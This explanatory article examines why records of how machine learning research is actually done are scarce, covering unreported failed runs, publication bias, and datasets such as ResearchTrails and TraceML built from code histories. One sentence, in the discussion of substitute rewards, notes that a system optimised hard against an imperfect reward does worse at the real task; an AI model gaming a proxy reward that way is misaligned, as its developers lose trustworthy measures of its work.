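# The scarcity of recorded research-process data for training AI to do machine learning research

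## What is research-process data, and why might training an AI researcher need it?

Research-process data are records of how researchers did their work, including their decisions and reasons, failed runs, and changes of plan. In machine learning, the field that builds programs by training them on data, researchers publish papers describing their results but release little of this material. Companies and university groups are now trying to build AI systems that do machine learning research. Some of the people involved think the lack of records holds this work back, since a system can hardly learn research from examples that nobody wrote down. Others reply that the records already exist in private, that AI systems will soon produce their own, or that nobody becomes a good researcher by copying another.

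### Fifty runs and one paper

A hypothetical project illustrates the kind of research-process data that goes missing. Two researchers want to know whether a small language model (a program that learns to predict text) learns faster when its training documents are ordered from easiest to hardest. They have six months and money for 50 training runs.

| Month | What happens | What the paper reports |
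|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six runs. Sorted documents beat shuffled ones by a clear margin. | Nothing |
| 2 | The margin comes from a bug: the sorting script also dropped several thousand damaged files, so the two models read different text. Six repeat runs with the files restored show no gain. | Nothing |
| 3 | Nine runs try three other measures of difficulty. Two do nothing. The last helps in one run out of three, and the researchers drop it. | Nothing |
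| 4 | One researcher reads the "hardest" documents and finds mostly garbled text. Four runs suggest that deleting it helps, whatever the order. The question changes from sorting to filtering. | Filtering, as if it had been the plan from the start |
| 5 | Eleven runs look for the right amount of text to delete. | A chart of five of the eleven settings |
| 6 | Fourteen runs compare filtering with random deletion at three model sizes. The largest size gets a single comparison, because the money runs out. | All fourteen runs |

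The paper is accurate, and honest by the field's standards, but it covers only 19 of the 50 runs. It reports that filtering beats random deletion but leaves out that sorting had no effect, which is a negative result (an experiment that did not show the hoped-for effect). Readers also could not guess that a faulty script supplied the first clue.

A research trajectory is the time-ordered sequence of decisions and results in one project. In the invented project, it is everything in the middle column. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the decisions in such sequences from the change histories of research code. It labels each decision as a change to the method, to the experiments that evaluate the method, or to an ablation, which tests how much each component matters. It also labels a decision as retained if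 it still stands at the end, superseded if another decision replaced it, or abandoned if it disappeared without a replacement. In the invented project, filtering was retained, sorting was superseded, and the last measure of difficulty was abandoned. Papers mostly describe what the researchers retained.

The middle column also shows research judgment, which many people call research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems and experiments, trusting or doubting results, and knowing when to stop. It took judgment to give up on a measure that helped one time in three, and to read the documents instead of launching another run. Part of this skill can be measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) fixes the research problem, has a model design the experiments and a separate coding program run them, and measures how much computing the model needs to reach a human expert's score. By its definition,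 a model that reaches that score with half the expert's experimental computing has twice the expert's experimental taste.

### Why the usual training method struggles

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. It suits programming because an automatic test can check the model's code within minutes, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that passed. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) credits such checkable rewards with large gains in mathematics and code, but calls them difficult to apply to judging research or generating ideas, where no answer key exists.

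Measuring the gain from a new idea for training language models requires training a model with it. Reinforcement learning samples a great many such ideas, which is why *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) calls the direct approach prohibitively costly. As a hypothetical but plausible example, suppose a round of reinforcement learning takes 8,000 attempts. If each attempt is a function that takes two minutes to test, a hundred machines can finish the round in under three hours. If each is a training idea that occupies a cluster of machines for three days, a hundred clusters need about eight months.

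A reward signal, or measure of success, is weak if it comes late, is expensive to obtain, is noisy, or only partly tracks what people want. The invented project has all four problems. Its result comes in month six and takes fourteen runs; one of the changes tested helped in only one of three runs, which could be luck; and a gain on small models may vanish on the large ones that companies care about. A good final result also does not reveal which intermediate steps produced it, and in the invented project a fair share of the credit belongs to a bug. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many cooperating AI agents for mathematics, names this difficulty in assigning credit as the main obstacle to learning from research trajectories.

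The contrast between coding and research is weaker for long projects, though. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* reproduces a comment on this by Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. He argues that a coding task that takes a person months may end in a test, but its intermediate outputs are often as hard to check as those of less clearly defined work. The length of a task, in software as well as research, is therefore part of what makes its reward weak.

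Imitation learning avoids much of it by training a model on demonstrations of how someone else acted. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised training to predict the demonstrator's next action. The data pair situations with the expert's actions and, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes, do not include a reward. This makes imitation learning attractive for research. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) observes that many settings in which language models act offer no checkable reward, or only sparse feedback after a long series of steps, and gives this as the reason to learn from other sources, including expert demonstrations.

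### The argument, and who disputes which step

Put together, the case for collecting research-process data has four steps:

1. The rewards available for research are weak.
2. A model can acquire research skill by imitation, which needs less reward.
3. Imitation needs demonstrations.
4. Demonstrations of research are scarce.

If all four hold, a shortage of records slows the training of AI researchers.

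Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. It is hard to deny that the rewards are weak, but developers are looking for substitutes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* rewards a model using signals derived from citations. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to grade research plans against criteria extracted from expert documents. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* trains against a model that predicts experimental outcomes, so judging a proposal takes one query instead of a training run. These substitutes introduce their own errors. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), which also uses predicted outcomes, cites the well-documented result that a system optimised hard against an imperfect reward ends up doing worse at the real task.

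The second step refers to "less reward" rather than no reward because somebody still has to judge outcomes to decide whose research deserves copying. This takes far less work than judging every choice, since one judgment of a researcher or a project can cover hundreds of recorded choices. The third step is nearly true by definition, but it sets a demanding standard for data. A demonstration pairs an action with the situation in which the expert took it, and in research that situation includes every disappointing run so far. The filtering paper contains the researchers' final method but almost none of the situations in which they chose it, and even millions of such papers would not supply what is missing.

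Gong and colleagues come closest to accepting the whole argument and its conclusion that the scarcity is a real limit. They call the lack of supervision, meaning examples a model could learn from, a central bottleneck for AI systems that explore scientific questions, and they built their dataset to ease it.

One objection to step four is that, although the public has few demonstrations, the companies training the strongest AI models already have the data. For example, Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay from an investment firm's publishing arm, says that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, could draw 129 decision points from real working sessions because its researchers work inside a tool that logs by default. This gives Anthropic an advantage over a laboratory where researchers do their reasoning in unrecorded conversations. But the logs may still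 not hold the reasons for most choices, since AI researchers also have unrecorded conversations.

Others expect AI agents to generate the missing demonstrations. This also challenges step four, by predicting that demonstrations will not stay scarce, because a system that does research leaves an agent trace, the log of its actions, tool outputs and results. *Scientist World* (2026) already records roughly 6,400 hours of such work, including failed experiments. The average attempt runs 25 experiments in 5.4 hours, on a fixed problem with a score at the end. Agents in that setting revise their ideas nearly four times on average, but they can't discover months into a project that they have been asking the wrong question. It is also unclear what a trace demonstrates if the agent that left it has poor judgment to begin with.

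The most radical objection is to step two. It holds that imitation is easy but does not convey research judgment, so even a complete archive of human projects would disappoint. One reason is that a model trained only on an expert's choices never observes what the other choices would have led to, as *Agent Learning via Early Experience* points out. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, gives another reason: imitation aims to replicate the expert, and the copy should not in general be expected to do better. The essay *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* goes further and describes agency as the key factor in long-term research taste, and exploration as one of the things that improve a learner's intuitions.

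Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight tasks. They estimate that the experimental taste of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The interval around the recent figure is wide, from 1.7 to 5 months. Even so, the result counts against the view that the shortage of public records has halted progress. It doesn't show which of the other positions is right, because private logs, reinforcement learning and scale could each explain the rise.

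### Sourbut's three routes and a shortcut

Oliver Sourbut, who published *You Can't Skip Exploration* in May 2025, wrote in an earlier online comment that he thinks an AI would need at least one of three things to choose better experiments. It could make far more experimental observations and develop its taste from them. It could gain more taste from each observation than any human does (superhuman sample efficiency). Or it could try to make up for weak taste with an extreme amount of deliberation. He expects steeply diminishing returns from deliberation, though he allows that sheer speed of thought might make it work.

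He then suggests a possible shortcut, in which an AI might learn enough from existing research logs or from interviews with researchers. The AI would still be competing with the experience of everyone in the organisation, which is larger than any log, tacit, and spread across many people.

The essay gives two reasons to expect less from such records. First, people learn more by attempting research than by reading or hearing about it, presumably because an account leaves out some of what the experience teaches. Second, taste loses value as a field moves on. Machine learning moves fast, so logs from 2022 would teach some instincts that were sound then but may not be now. If Sourbut is right, old records could give an AI a start, but it would need another way to keep its judgment current.

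### What a complete decision record contains

How good a start depends on what the records contain. A decision record is an entry for a single choice. Air Street Press proposes six fields for it. The essay comes from an investor, is mostly about biology and reports no trial of the scheme; it concedes that a history of this kind is "not yet a training set". As a specification the list is still useful. This is how it would look for the choice in month three of the invented project:

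- Evidence available at the time: two measures of difficulty do nothing, and one helps in one run of three.
- Options considered: repeat the promising measure, try a new one, or stop and look at the data.
- Expected result, confidence and cost of each: repeating it has perhaps one chance in five of showing a real effect and takes six runs; a new measure has worse odds and takes three; looking at the data costs an afternoon and might show nothing.
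- Choice and reason: drop the measure and look at the data, because six runs are too many to spend on a long shot.
- Outcome: the hardest documents turn out to be garbled.
- Revised belief: the quality of the text matters more than its order.

The researchers would have to write the first four entries before they knew the fifth. If they filled in the form in month six, they would probably remember suspecting the data all along. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) finds this weakness in most potential sources, including laboratory notebooks and code histories. They often leave out the alternatives or rationalise the decision afterwards.

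According to the same work, a failure is informative only if its cause is visible. An entry that reads "sorting, no gain" could mean that the idea is wrong, that the code is broken, or that three runs were too few to tell, and each calls for a different next step. Published negative results are often no clearer. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals, only 30% of which discussed statistical power (whether the study was large enough to detect the effect).

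Even a perfect entry lacks the outcomes of options that nobody tried, which is known as the selective labels problem. As a result, according to Air Street Press, a record can teach a model to imitate a laboratory's taste without establishing that the taste was good. A model can also mistake a local shortage for a general rule. In the invented project, two researchers who were short of money dropped a measure, and a model that copies them may learn that such measures are not worth repeating. The essay proposes that laboratories occasionally pay to run their second choice. In the invented project, that would have taken six runs, about a fifth of what the pair had left.

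## What do machine learning papers leave out?

Most machine learning papers contain a sentence such as "we trained with a learning rate of 0.0003". The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the numbers inside the model. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training starts. The sentence helps another group repeat the run, but it doesn't explain where the number came from. In a hypothetical but ordinary project, four kinds of information could be missing behind it:

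- Failed runs: training collapsed at 0.003, and at 0.001 the new method lost to an older one.
- Options considered but never run: one researcher wanted to lower the rate gradually during training, but the group had no machine time left.
- Reasons for choices: the group tried 0.0003 because a colleague had used it in another project.
- Order of events: the group switched to 0.0003 only after losing, and never gave the older method the same second chance.

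Failed runs usually leave dated files that show the order of events, but researchers' reasons and the options they didn't try are lost unless somebody writes them down. Gong and colleagues recover some abandoned decisions from code histories, but those histories don't include ideas that were rejected in conversation before anyone coded them.

### Medawar's talk and Rosenthal's file drawer

Scientists complained about this long before machine learning was a large field. In a 1963 BBC radio talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar answered yes. (Some copies are dated 1964; the BBC's *Programme Index* lists a second broadcast in January 1964.) He meant that the paper misrepresents the thinking that produced the work, not that scientists misreport facts.

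Medawar blamed the format of scientific papers. In the results section, authors pretend that they gathered facts without expecting anything, and in the discussion they pretend to wonder whether the facts mean anything. In his view, research really begins with an expectation, which determines which observations count as relevant and which experiments seem worth doing. A reader who doesn't know the expectation therefore cannot make sense of those choices. He proposed moving the discussion to the front.

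That remedy would do little for machine learning, where authors normally state their idea on the first page. But they may have had the idea after seeing the results, as the researchers in the invented filtering project did. Psychologists call this HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known", and *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) takes its title from the term. Medawar's complaint therefore still applies to how papers report reasons and the order of events, although the format he disliked has partly gone.

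The usual name for the loss of failed experiments comes from Robert Rosenthal's *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). Rosenthal wrote that nobody can tell how many studies in a field go unreported. In the worst case, which he called the extreme view, journals print the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. He proposed limiting this worry by calculating how many unreported null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

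For example, suppose ten published studies each find an effect two standard errors above zero, and the unreported ones average zero. The usual way to pool studies is to add up their z-scores (each effect divided by its standard error) and divide by the square root of the number of studies. Here the z-scores add up to 20, so the pooled score falls to 1.645, the conventional threshold for a one-sided test, when there are about 148 studies in total. It would therefore take about 138 unreported studies to bring the result down to the threshold, which may be more than the field could have produced.

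The calculation needs a test statistic from each study, and machine learning papers often don't include one. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a large medical imaging conference. Over 80% printed the winning method's scores in bold, but only 13% of the image classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers attempted a significance test.

### How much goes unreported?

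There is no good estimate of the share of machine learning experiments that go unpublished. An estimate would need a list of experiments made before the results came in. Psychology has something close to this in Registered Reports, which a journal promises to publish whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Machine learning has no such baseline because registering a plan in advance has not become common there, according to *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024).

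The answer would also depend on whether we count runs or whole projects. In the invented project, 31 of 50 runs went unreported, yet the project counts as published. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) illustrates the loss of whole projects with an imaginary case in which ten teams try the same promising idea, eight get disappointing results, and only the two successes are published. The case is imaginary because, according to the article, real ones stay unpublished.

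The best measurements of what papers leave out come from one subfield, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that compared the speed of machine learning with that of standard numerical methods. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster and four reported that it was slower. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad results, and none mentioned only bad ones.

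McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of the 76 papers that reported a win for machine learning had used a weak baseline (the existing method it was compared with). Often they compared a quick, rough learned solver with a slow, precise standard one, which would also have run faster at lower precision. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the learned solver lost seven. In one case, a claimed 12-fold speed-up became a slowdown of at least 35-fold.

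McGreivy and Hakim also tested whether authors withhold bad news. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of learned solver, are known to be slower than standard methods at these problems, and McGreivy and Hakim assume that the people who publish on them know this. If authors reported speed whatever the outcome, papers on these networks would mention it about as often as the 76 winners did. But 80% of the winners gave it in the abstract, compared with 8% of a sample of 60 papers on the slower networks, and only seven of the 60 mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence rather than proof. It covers one subfield and only comparisons missing from published papers, so it doesn't show how many projects never became papers.

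Papers also leave out much of the tuning, the search for good hyperparameters. *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) examined 21 papers from 2022 on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. Only two documented the tuning fully, and six gave no information on baseline tuning. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) reports that 94% of the papers it reviewed omit the ranges searched for the baselines, and none gives the baselines' best settings.

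Shehzad and Jannach ran seven recent recommenders on three datasets, first with arbitrary settings and then with tuned ones. On every dataset the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one, so an author could have made any of the seven look best by tuning only that model. A simple linear method would have come first on all three datasets, but a paper comparing only recent neural models would leave it out.

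It is less clear whether researchers skip the tuning or just don't write it down. The *survey of machine learning experimental methods at neurips2019 and iclr2020* asked authors at two leading conferences, and most respondents said they had tuned their baselines. However, fewer than half of the authors replied, and careful ones may have been more likely to reply. Nearly half of those who tuned did it by hand, which leaves no search script to share. By contrast, *Introducing LensKit-Auto, an Experimental Automated Recommender System (AutoRecSys) Toolkit* (2023) reports that 21 of 33 papers using one popular software library had neither tuned its algorithms nor selected among them. Probably both happen. The result is similar for anyone collecting research-process data, since the paper doesn't show what the authors tried.

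Papers leave out details needed to reproduce even the successful work they describe. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked the text of 23 papers from a 2024 conference against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. The text fully specified 45.4% of the requirements. Missing hyperparameters accounted for about a quarter of the gaps.

### Incentives, and the venues that push against them

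Karl and colleagues admit that they have had papers rejected for uncompetitive results. Conference guidelines ask reviewers to weigh novelty, significance and relevance. These are hard to judge, and Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers have come to rely on the performance score instead. Researchers who expect such rejections abandon underperforming methods early, or choose projects that are unlikely to underperform.

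Researchers may turn negative results into positive ones before publication through selective reporting, a new interpretation or a different analysis, according to *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017). McGreivy and Hakim think this can happen without bad intentions, because people who want to find uses for machine learning in science are less interested in reporting where it is useless. They add that academic careers and well-paid industry jobs depend on the belief that it will be useful.

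Competition also discourages researchers from publishing failures, since telling a rival that a route is a dead end may save the rival months. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which researchers and society both gain from publishing failures, provided the contest is not winner-takes-all, but a race to beat the best published score is close to that.

Page limits don't fully explain why papers leave out tuning details. Shehzad and Jannach found that authors typically give tuning and similar details about one paragraph, which they suggest may be due to lack of space. But code repositories have no page limit, and they had similar gaps. Ten of the 21 papers they studied linked to a working repository, and none of the ten repositories contained the code for the hyperparameter search or for the baselines.

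A few venues invite negative results. Karl and colleagues list an online journal, *Interesting Negative Results in Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning*, which had seen little activity in the years before 2024. The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, were still running, and the 2023 edition covered the failures of large general-purpose models. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) accepts unexpected or negative findings that matter for later research or expose bad practice.

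Karl and colleagues do not count the papers these venues have published, but the number must be small compared with the field's output, which they put at more than 4,000 papers a month in 2023. If the venues together published 100 papers a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would account for about one paper in 480.

The negative results that do get published are also a skewed sample. Karl and colleagues observe that researchers find it easier to publish the failings of an established method than the failure of their own new one. Their example is a 1994 study by Bengio and colleagues of why a popular type of neural network was hard to train. A model learning to do research would need many more examples of people giving up on their own ideas, because researchers often have to decide whether to do so.

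Publishing every failure would not be sensible. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* concedes that most researchers have more disappointing ideas than good ones, and says that publishing all the disappointing ones would be impossible and uninteresting. Lee replies that language models have made failures easy to search, which weakens the old reason for not publishing them, but warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than none.

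### Four explanations for one failed run

Even a careful, honest note can be as ambiguous as the "sorting, no gain" entry in the invented project, and finding the true explanation can take far more work than the experiment did. Suppose a researcher thinks a language model will learn more from the same text if it has to predict the next two words instead of one. She trains two small models, one on each task, and tests both on predicting the next word. The ordinary model gets 31.4% right and the two-word model 31.0%. She writes "two-word prediction: no gain" and moves on, but her result fits at least four explanations.

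| What was at fault | What may have happened | How to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A slip made the model predict the third word instead of the second | Run the code on a ten-word sentence and read the targets | An hour |
| Tuning | The learning rate suited the ordinary model, and the harder task needed a lower one | Try six rates for each model | 12 runs |
| Scale | A small model has no capacity to spare for a second word, but a larger one does | Repeat both runs at ten times the size | 2 runs, each about 10 times as expensive |
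| Idea | Predicting a second word teaches nothing useful | Rule out the other three | All of the above |

Checking whether tuning or scale explains a result from two small runs would take as much compute as 32 such runs. Few researchers would use that much compute on an idea they already doubt.

The example is invented, but such faults are common enough. Shehzad and Jannach had to leave several models out of their experiment because the ready-made code scored about a factor of ten below the published results. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied searches of 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot's joints, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a method that was behind after 50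 trials could be ahead after 200. In the survey of conference authors, a typical search used fewer than 50 trials.

The researcher's note records only that she dropped the idea. If the code was at fault, training a model on the note would teach it to abandon good ideas after a bug.

Failures can still be useful training data. Lee cites a chemistry study in which adding failed reactions to a language model's training improved its predictions of reaction outcomes, though that is a narrower task than deciding whether to give up on an idea. Lee also suggests sorting failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. To test whether these labels help, Lee proposes comparing how well language models predict the outcomes of clinical trials when given records of other, past trials with and without the cause of each failure. The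 paper reports no results from this test. The researcher's note would belong with the cases where nobody can tell, and if it were labeled that way, a reader would at least know not to count the run against the idea.

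## How much of a project can be recovered from its code history?

Few researchers keep notes on every run, but nearly all save their code, usually with Git, a program that also keeps old versions. Whenever a researcher records a set of changes, Git stores them in the project's repository as a commit, with the date, a short message and the exact lines added and removed. If somebody adds a sorting script in January and deletes it in March, the history still contains the script and both dates.

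Gong and colleagues used code histories to build ResearchTrails, a dataset of 599 research trajectories from NeurIPS papers, which they then used to help models predict a researcher's next decision. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the histories of machine learning competition entries, many of whose saved versions have scores, and compares them with the work of AI agents. Both groups relied on language models to interpret the code because a commit records what changed but seldom why.

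### From commits to decisions

To find papers with a usable history, Gong and colleagues take the list of NeurIPS papers, look up each preprint (the version that authors post online, often before the conference), and search its main text for a link to GitHub, which hosts most public repositories. They keep a repository only if its front page contains the paper's full title, it has at least five commits from before the preprint, those commits span at least 30 days, and at least two of the messages contain research-related words.

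The pipeline then stores the history up to the end of the month in which the preprint appeared. For code and configuration files, it keeps the text of the first version and only the changes after that. For logs and trained models, it keeps little more than the file's name and size.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, then reads the commits in order, in batches, together with the decisions it has already found. It labels each commit as irrelevant, as supporting or revising a known decision, as starting a new one, as containing several, or as uncertain. If one commit adds a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to make small), adds a comparison with another method, and tidies up a file, the model should extract two decisions and ignore the tidying. It sets uncertain commits aside until later ones make their purpose clear.

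A search over many values of one setting counts as a single decision, so the eleven runs in month five of the invented filtering project would be one entry.

The model also receives the paper's title and abstract, but only to judge whether a change concerns the paper. Its instructions forbid it to treat them as evidence or to invent motives, causes or failed experiments. This is sensible because a model given the tidy published account could easily interpret the commits to fit it.

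Finally, each decision must include quotations from the code changes that support it. The pipeline compares every quotation with the stored history, discards any that doesn't match exactly, and rejects any decision that has no valid quotation left. The surviving decisions have 7.5 citations on average.

### Why 96% of the papers drop out

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
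| NeurIPS papers | 2,790 | 3,587 | 4,544 | 4,313 | 15,234 |
| Papers paired with a repository | 845 | 1,198 | 1,594 | 1,400 | 5,037 |
| Repositories with a usable history | 111 | 168 | 229 | 169 | 677 |
| Trajectories with at least five decisions | 90 | 150 | 204 | 155 | 599 |
| Decisions | 2,176 | 3,593 | 5,260 | 2,242 | 13,271 |

Only about one paper in 25 yields a trajectory. The largest loss comes at the start, where the search found no repository link for 6,068 papers. The search skipped references and appendices, so it may have missed links to published code for some of these papers.

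The second loss came from repositories with too little history. Of the 5,037 paired repositories, 1,098 had fewer than five commits in all, another 1,592 had fewer than five before the preprint, and a further 1,262 had a pre-publication history shorter than 30 days. Together these make up 78% of the repositories. The most likely explanation is that most researchers develop their code in private and upload a clean copy when the paper is ready. Their histories may well exist on somebody's computer, but the public repositories don't contain them.

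The remaining trajectories have a median length of 15 decisions, and the longest has 205. Of all decisions, 51% change the experiments, 39% change the method, and 9% are ablations, which in this dataset also include most changes to the method's settings. The projects are probably not typical, since they come from the minority of groups that worked in a repository from early on and later made it public.

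### The decisions behind Curvature Tuning

One trajectory that Gong and colleagues print in detail comes from a project on activation functions, which a neural network applies to the numbers that pass between its layers. ReLU, a very common one, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner. *Curvature Tuning* (Hu and Balestriero, 2025) proposes rounding that corner in a trained network, using a single number, β, to control how round it is.

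The trajectory shows 23 selected decisions, made between September 2024 and February 2025. In outline:

- **6 to 10 September:** The researchers replace ReLU with a smooth curve and train small networks with it. Four days after the first version they rewrite the formula as x·σ(βx/(1 − β)), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As β approaches 1, this becomes ordinary ReLU.
- **11 to 23 September:** They now train with ReLU and swap in the curve afterwards. They try this on image classifiers, on well-trained and badly trained networks, on noisy data, and on images altered to fool the network.
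- **22 October to 11 November:** When they apply a network to a new task, they have to fit a new final layer. They compare fitting it before the swap with fitting it afterwards, and keep the second order. They also try the method on segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image.
- **25 November:** They replace the formula with a mixture of the old curve and a second one, half of each by default.
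- **27 December to 4 February:** They vary the mixture, test more sizes of network, and try an older design called VGG-19, which they then replace with a newer one called Swin.

The abstract by Hu and Balestriero reports the project's final results, including a 2.57% improvement for one network across 17 datasets that it was not trained on. It omits the earlier formulas, the noisy data, the segmentation and VGG-19, which an abstract has no room for. It also describes the method as training-free, but the summary of the trajectory adds that someone must still fit a new final layer for each new task.

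A reader can recover a good deal of the project from its code history. The history shows that the central idea changed within a week from a new way to train networks to a way to adjust networks that are already trained, and that the formula went through three versions.

The trajectory doesn't show why the researchers made a change. On 25 November, for example, they mixed the old curve, which never rises above ReLU, with a second one that never falls below it. Mixing them could cancel some of the error. A reader can work this out from the formulas, but the trajectory doesn't record whether the researchers reasoned this way or simply found that the mixture scored better.

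The results are missing too. The pipeline deletes the outputs stored in notebooks (documents that hold code together with what it printed), because rerunning a notebook would otherwise look like a change to the project. It keeps only the names of logs. A model trained on this trajectory could learn that the researchers moved from VGG-19 to Swin, but not how well VGG-19 had performed.

Another trajectory comes from a project on speeding up language and image models. In March 2024 the researchers changed a score from an average to the sum plus the average. This multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking is unchanged. The list of decisions includes this observation but still classes the change as a revision of the method, and nothing shows whether the researchers noticed at the time.

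### What the outcome labels mean

Across the dataset, 76.3% of decisions are retained, 12.1% superseded and 11.5% abandoned. The abandoned decisions number roughly 1,500, or two to three per project. This is a real gain over published papers, where such decisions hardly appear.

The retained share is probably too high, however, because the instructions make "retained" the default unless something in the code shows that the researchers dropped or replaced the decision. Researchers who give up on an experiment may leave its script in the folder, and the script then counts as retained.

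The distinction between the other two labels is also unclear. Under the instructions, "superseded" applies only when there is a clear replacement, and doubtful cases are labeled "abandoned". In the Curvature Tuning example, the list of decisions marks VGG-19 as superseded by Swin, but the summary of the same trajectory includes VGG-19 among the abandoned explorations.

More importantly, none of the three labels shows whether a decision was good. A component may have been retained because it worked, or because the deadline arrived before anyone tested it properly. An abandoned component is even more ambiguous than the note "two-word prediction: no gain", because the code history doesn't include the result.

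### Kaggle histories have scores

Competitions fill part of that gap. On the website Kaggle, an organiser publishes a dataset and a measure of success, entrants submit predictions, and a leaderboard ranks the entrants. Many entrants write their code in online notebooks, and Kaggle keeps each version they choose to save.

Yan and colleagues collected public notebooks from 134 competitions and matched the saved versions with their leaderboard scores and their authors' Kaggle ranks. They worked out which version was based on which from each notebook's history, Kaggle's records of who copied whose notebook, and similarities in the code. They kept only notebooks with at least one score and at least five versions, all saved between the competition's launch and deadline and spanning at least three days. They also removed repeated submissions in which the score changed but the code did not.

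Of 5,048 candidate notebooks, 4,465 passed. Most of the rejected notebooks had no version from before the deadline, and these typically appeared about ten months after it. Excluding them was a good decision, because a write-up written after the winner is known is closer to a paper than to a working record.

The result is 149,483 code versions, an average of 33 per notebook. *TraceML* states in its abstract that every version has a score, but reports in an appendix that 45% of human versions do. If that share holds across the dataset, about 67,000 versions have scores. That is still far more than ResearchTrails, which has none.

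Yan and colleagues give an example from a competition to predict how difficult a text is to read, in which lower scores are better. The competitor, who holds Kaggle's top rank, Grandmaster, saved 20 versions of the code.

| Versions | What changed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 14 | Switched to a larger language model, and repaired the code that reloads its trained weights | 0.535 to 0.509 |
| 14 to 15 | Added random noise to the answers used in training | No score |
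| 15 to 16 | Repaired the code that reads the answers used for validation | 0.4989, the best of the series |
| 16 to 17 | Trained for longer | 0.5062, slightly worse |

The last row is a small negative result, with its number, of a kind that papers rarely report. The first row is less clear because the author changed the model and fixed a fault in the same step, so we can't tell from the score which of the two reduced the error. Version 16 has the same problem, since it also includes the noise that the author added one version earlier and never scored.

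Two of the four steps repair faults. ResearchTrails would often leave such steps out, because its instructions exclude bug fixes unless they alter the method or its evaluation. In the human part of TraceML, 11.1% of the steps contain an edit that explicitly fixes an error. Such repairs are some of the most useful examples in either dataset for teaching a model when to suspect the code instead of the idea.

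### Closer to research, or larger?

TraceML and ResearchTrails draw on similar amounts of raw material. TraceML has nearly 150,000 saved versions, while ResearchTrails has 13,271 decisions that a language model found by reading 117,852 commits, 57% of which it judged irrelevant to the research. Comparing versions with commits is fairer than comparing them with decisions, which makes TraceML look about ten times larger, because many versions contain only housekeeping and a decision may combine a dozen commits. TraceML's advantages are its scores and its larger number of projects.

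ResearchTrails is closer to research than Kaggle histories are, because its researchers chose their own question, experiments and methods to compare against. In a Kaggle competition, the organiser fixes the question, the data and the measure of success, so entrants only have to find the best score before the deadline. Someone who studied only Kaggle histories could become very good at improving a model without ever having to ask whether the measure was worth improving.

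However, every project in ResearchTrails ended in a paper at a leading conference. Projects that researchers abandoned are excluded, so a model can't learn from the dataset when to give up a whole project. TraceML's notebooks were selected without regard to their final result, and more than half won no medal, though entrants still chose which notebooks to make public.

Copying complicates both. About 8% of the notebooks began as a copy of another, and 24% contain at least one version that nearly duplicates somebody else's code. In the project on faster models, the first decision was to run an earlier method's code, and it is dated 15 months before the second. That code was probably imported with its commit history, in which case the trajectory begins with other people's commits.

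### How far to trust the labels

Yan and colleagues had too many versions to label by hand, so they used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label a selection, then trained two much smaller models to imitate it and label the rest. The labels describe what each version contains, what each edit does, how large the edit is, and what it was for. The label for whether the score rose or fell comes from the leaderboard, not from a model.

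The labels are more reliable for the stage of work than for the type of edit. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with their teacher's labels, the small models score 0.978 for the eight broad stages, such as preparing data or training, and 0.733 for the type of edit.

The purpose of an edit is harder to recover. When people checked 100 of these labels, they agreed with 81. Of the 40 that came from human entrants, they agreed with 80%, give or take 12 points. Two language models labelling 499 edits independently had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed slightly less on the size of an edit (0.58), which is surprising because a program could largely measure size by counting lines.

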